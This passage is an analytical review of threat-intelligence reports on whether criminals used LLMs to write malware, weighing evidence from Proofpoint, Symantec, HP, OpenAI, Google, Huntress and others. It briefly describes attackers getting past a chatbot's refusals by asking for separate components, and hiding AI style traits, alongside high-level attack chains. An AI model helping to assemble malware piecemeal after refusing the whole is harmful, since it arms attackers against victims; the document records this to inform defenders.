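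Proofpoint had a script from a real criminal attack, whereas the forum tools had no known victims and the February disclosures listed requests but included no attack files. The TA547 campaign was an early case of its kind and may have been the first to attract wide attention. No one can know whether it was the very first, because an LLM-written script that no analyst recognised would have left no public record.

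### Similar scripts in 2024

In July 2024, the security company Symantec's *Growing Number of Threats Leveraging AI* described an attack that followed almost the same steps as the Metro campaign. The emails were about an urgent financing problem and gave the password for an attached ZIP file. The ZIP contained an LNK file that started a PowerShell script, and one of the final programs was Rhadamanthys. The script had grammatical one-line comments explaining its functions and variables. Symantec's researchers got similar code from ChatGPT with a few simple prompts, but this test had the same weakness as BleepingComputer's.

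Symantec did not name TA547 or anyone else as the attacker. The attackers targeted a wide range of sectors and also delivered CleanUpLoader, a backdoor that Proofpoint had not reported in the German attack.

TA547 may have sent both sets of emails, since it kept using Rhadamanthys throughout 2024. Two groups may also have got their scripts from the same source, or two people may have separately asked a chatbot for the same thing. If the attackers were the same or shared a script, Symantec was examining the same evidence as Proofpoint, and its agreement shows only that two teams of analysts drew the same conclusion from the scripts' comments. Scripts from separate chatbot requests would be stronger evidence, because the same unusual style would have appeared twice independently.

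The published details don't show whether the two reports describe the same campaign, because Symantec listed hashes of five PowerShell scripts but no network addresses, and Proofpoint listed network addresses but no hashes. Proofpoint could compare its copy of the script with Symantec's list, but a mismatch would prove little, because changing a single character in a file changes its hash. Until somebody makes a fuller comparison, it is safer to treat the two reports as one piece of evidence.

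In September, HP (2024) announced that a different attack had targeted French speakers with scripts in VBScript and JavaScript, which installed AsyncRAT, a freely available program for spying on a computer. Comments explained each line of the scripts, and the functions and variables had French names. HP Wolf Security (2024), the company's security arm, thought it "highly likely" that the attackers had used generative AI, and called earlier evidence of AI-written attack code "limited".

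Patrick Schläpfer, a researcher at HP, argued that attackers usually hide their intentions, so code that includes explanations of what it does suggests the use of an AI assistant. His argument applies less well to the Metro loader, because somebody had scrambled that script to hide its contents. The French names are also ambiguous, because a chatbot may well use French when asked in French, but a French-speaking programmer might choose the same names.

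The security company Expel obtained a script that an attacker had used to send phishing emails, because the attacker mistakenly attached it to the emails instead of the intended bait. Walton (2024), in *Expel Quarterly Threat Report Q2 2024 volume II*, judged from the script's style that an AI had written it. The script took a list of email addresses and put each recipient's domain and random numbers in the subject line.

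Victims would not normally see such code. Expel's *How phishing threat actors are using AI* cites an earlier warning by John Hultquist of the security company Mandiant that defenders would often be unable to see how attackers used AI, because most attackers would use it to work more efficiently. If he is right, scripts like TA547's, which have to reach the victim's computer to work, are only the visible part of criminals' AI use and may not be typical of it.

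Walton's other example is an infostealer apparently written by a Vietnamese developer. Some sections had comments and followed a standard Python style guide, and the rest did neither. This allows a better comparison, because the uncommented sections were presumably the developer's own writing, and Proofpoint had no such sample for TA547. Copying from another programmer could produce the same mix, but a developer who simply liked to comment would probably have done so throughout.

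HP's data and Expel's cases came from April to June 2024, and Symantec published in July. Criminals may have started using LLMs that spring, but analysts had also just read about the TA547 script and knew what to look for. None of the three companies reported how often it had seen such comments in earlier years, so their reports don't show whether criminals were using LLMs more or analysts were more likely to notice.

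### The requests themselves

An AI company can see what its users ask for, so it does not have to guess from style whether AI was involved. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) counted more than 20 operations since the start of the year. Most of the cases it described were influence or spam campaigns. Three concerned hacking by groups that OpenAI believed were based in China or Iran.

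SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese group, tried to phish OpenAI's employees with a ZIP file containing an LNK file, the combination TA547 had used. After a tip from outside, OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the attack. Their users had asked for help with code that sent text messages and for attachment names that would avoid being blocked. None of the example requests OpenAI published was for the LNK file or the malware it installed. OpenAI had both the attack file and the account records, but it did not report that its model had written any part of the file.

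OpenAI's *STORM-0817* (2024) describes a more direct link to malware. STORM-0817, an Iranian actor, used ChatGPT to debug a program for spying on Android phones. Its requests for help with the server that would control the phones also revealed to OpenAI a web domain it was using for tests.

The case most similar to TA547's work came a year later. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts that apparently belonged to Russian-speaking criminals, who had posted evidence of their activity in a Telegram channel. They wanted tools for stealing passwords and controlling computers remotely. The model refused openly malicious requests, so they asked for separate components and probably assembled them elsewhere. One component was code for running a program in memory, as TA547's loader did. This makes it more plausible that a chatbot would have helped with the Metro script.

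OpenAI also noticed that many of the requests required deep knowledge of Windows, and that the users returned to the same code across several conversations. Analysts could hardly have learned this from a finished script. But OpenAI could not verify what happened outside ChatGPT, so it documented the requests without confirming an attack. The TA547 attack is publicly known, but there is no public record of anyone asking an AI model to write its script.

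An AI company and a security company have each reported evidence that one group of attackers used LLMs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links a set of Chinese-language accounts to the group, which the security company Volexity calls UTA0388. At least one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages, and the users' programming work resembled GOVERSHELL, malware that Volexity had found in the group's attacks. Volexity had its own evidence that the group used LLMs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*. OpenAI knew of Volexity's work, so the two findings are not fully independent, but they rest on different kinds of evidence.

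### What account records miss

TA547 does not appear in these OpenAI reports, but that is only weak evidence that it did not use ChatGPT. OpenAI has to recognise a user as a criminal before it can report on them, and two of its three hacking cases from October 2024 began with tips. Many requests also fall into what OpenAI calls a "gray zone", because translating a text, modifying code or creating a website may be innocent or part of an attack.

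An AI company's records also cover only its own service. The users of the UTA0388 accounts had asked ChatGPT about automating work with its rival DeepSeek, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) again noted that attackers may use different models at different stages. Criminals who run a model on their own computers leave no record with any AI company.

An AI company may match accounts to a known campaign and still have little evidence about how the malware was made. OpenAI found that a group of Korean-language accounts overlapped with attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions, but it had no evidence that its models had produced the malware used in those attacks.

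Google faced a similar limit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a criminal group's script for exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a system administration tool. Based on the script's structure and content, much as Proofpoint had, the researchers concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped. They did not believe it was Google's own Gemini.

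### Stronger clues than comments

Google's researchers had evidence besides the script's many tutorial-like comments. The script also contained an invented severity score for a flaw that was not yet public, though such scores normally describe known flaws. A criminal had no obvious reason to make up a score, and LLMs are known for producing plausible but false details.

Microsoft's reasoning was weaker in a case it published in September 2025. Its analysts found a phishing attachment that posed as a PDF but was an SVG file, an image format that can contain code. The attackers hid the code in a long string of business words such as "revenue" and "risk". The analysts suspected AI and asked Security Copilot, Microsoft's own AI assistant, whether an LLM had written the file. It answered that this was highly likely and gave five reasons, including long descriptive names, needless complexity and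 generic comments.

Microsoft gave no error rate for such answers and did not report asking the same question about comparable files written by people. Some of the reasons are also open to doubt. For example, the names ended in random characters, which an ordinary scrambling tool could have added.

The script that Huntress recovered from a hacked server in June 2026 contained more evidence of how it was made. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* gives its title as "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED". AD is Active Directory, the Windows system for managing an organisation's users and computers. Huntress inferred that the intruder had kept pasting error messages into a chatbot until the code worked. The script also contained an example server name that the intruder should have replaced with a real one. It tried five ways of finding the server that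 manages the network, where Huntress would expect a person to choose one or two, and it produced a formatted web page about the data it had collected.

The unfilled placeholder and the title about repairs are left over from the making of the script, and a careful human author would be unlikely to leave them in. They also suggest that the intruder barely read the code. Huntress called the script "undeniably" AI-generated, which is slightly too strong, since people also share templates with placeholders. Still, the evidence that AI wrote it is stronger than the evidence for TA547's loader, in which Proofpoint reported no such leftovers.

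Careful criminals may come to leave fewer clues of this kind. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a scam network had asked ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which many people associated with AI. If others do the same, the files that analysts recognise as AI-written will increasingly come from careless users.

### When every script is new

Security products recognise SharpHound, a well-known program for mapping networks, as soon as an intruder installs it. Huntress concluded that an LLM can instead write a new script for the same job each time, which seems to conflict with Proofpoint's claim that the defence stays the same.

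But Proofpoint's claim was mainly about detection by behaviour, which Huntress also recommends. Microsoft blocked the SVG emails partly because they were addressed to their own sender and led to a known phishing domain, and neither signal depended on whether an LLM wrote the code. One-off scripts make signatures less effective, but that problem is older than LLMs, since scrambling a script differently for each attack also changes its hash.

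The intruder in Huntress's case ran the script within minutes of logging in. About half an hour later, they started a tool for copying files to cloud storage, and Huntress's account implies that some data left the network. Detecting the script by its behaviour would have prevented this only if somebody had acted on the alert within that half hour.

### Two counts from 2026

Unit 42 gathered its 405 samples from its company's analysis reports, the malware-sharing service VirusTotal and published research. It accepted anything with a connection to AI, even cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the filename. Twelve of the samples turned up on customers' computers between December 2024 and June 2025. That 3% is the share of this broad collection that reached one company's customers, not the share of malware that LLMs write. Most of the other samples were researchers' demonstrations, security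 tests or ordinary malware with AI branding. The customer data ended more than a year before Unit 42 published its findings, so the count doesn't cover attacks like the one Huntress saw.

Unit 42's list of the 12 samples includes eight versions of the FunkSec ransomware, although the accompanying text mentions seven. Several researchers believe an LLM partly wrote FunkSec. Another of the 12 samples is a malicious app that posed as a recipe finder.

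The remaining three, including the copy of Rhadamanthys, have the same hashes as files in Symantec's 2024 report. Unit 42 counted the stealer because of "previous reporting", presumably Symantec's, on how it reached victims. Symantec had not suggested that an LLM wrote the stealer itself. The stealer therefore seems to have been counted as "AI-enabled malware" because of the comments in a script used earlier in the attack.

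Arctic Wolf instead searched several malware collections using rules meant to detect supposed traces of an LLM, and 22,331 files matched between February 2025 and February 2026. The rule for emoji in scripts produced the most matches, 30% of the total, while a rule for scripts with more comments than code produced 5%. Analysts then examined 92 scripts by hand, but they chose these for variety and unusual features, so the 92 cannot represent the whole collection.

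Files selected by their comments cannot show whether comments identify LLM code. The rules would count a wordy human-written script as AI-assisted and miss an LLM's script that had no telltale signs. A proper test would count how often the rules match scripts known to be written by people and scripts known to be written by LLMs. Arctic Wolf published no such comparison. Even a small error rate would matter at this scale. If, hypothetically, the rules wrongly matched one in 100 human-written files, two million such files would produce 20,000 false matches.

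The trend is also hard to interpret. Arctic Wolf linked a surge in matches to DeepSeek's R1 model, released on 20 January 2025. Its monthly counts rose from 155 in February to 1,441 in March, but it has no counts from before the release to compare them with. From March onwards, the counts fluctuated without steady growth. Arctic Wolf also did not publish how many files it had searched, so nobody can calculate what share of all malware the 22,331 matches represent.
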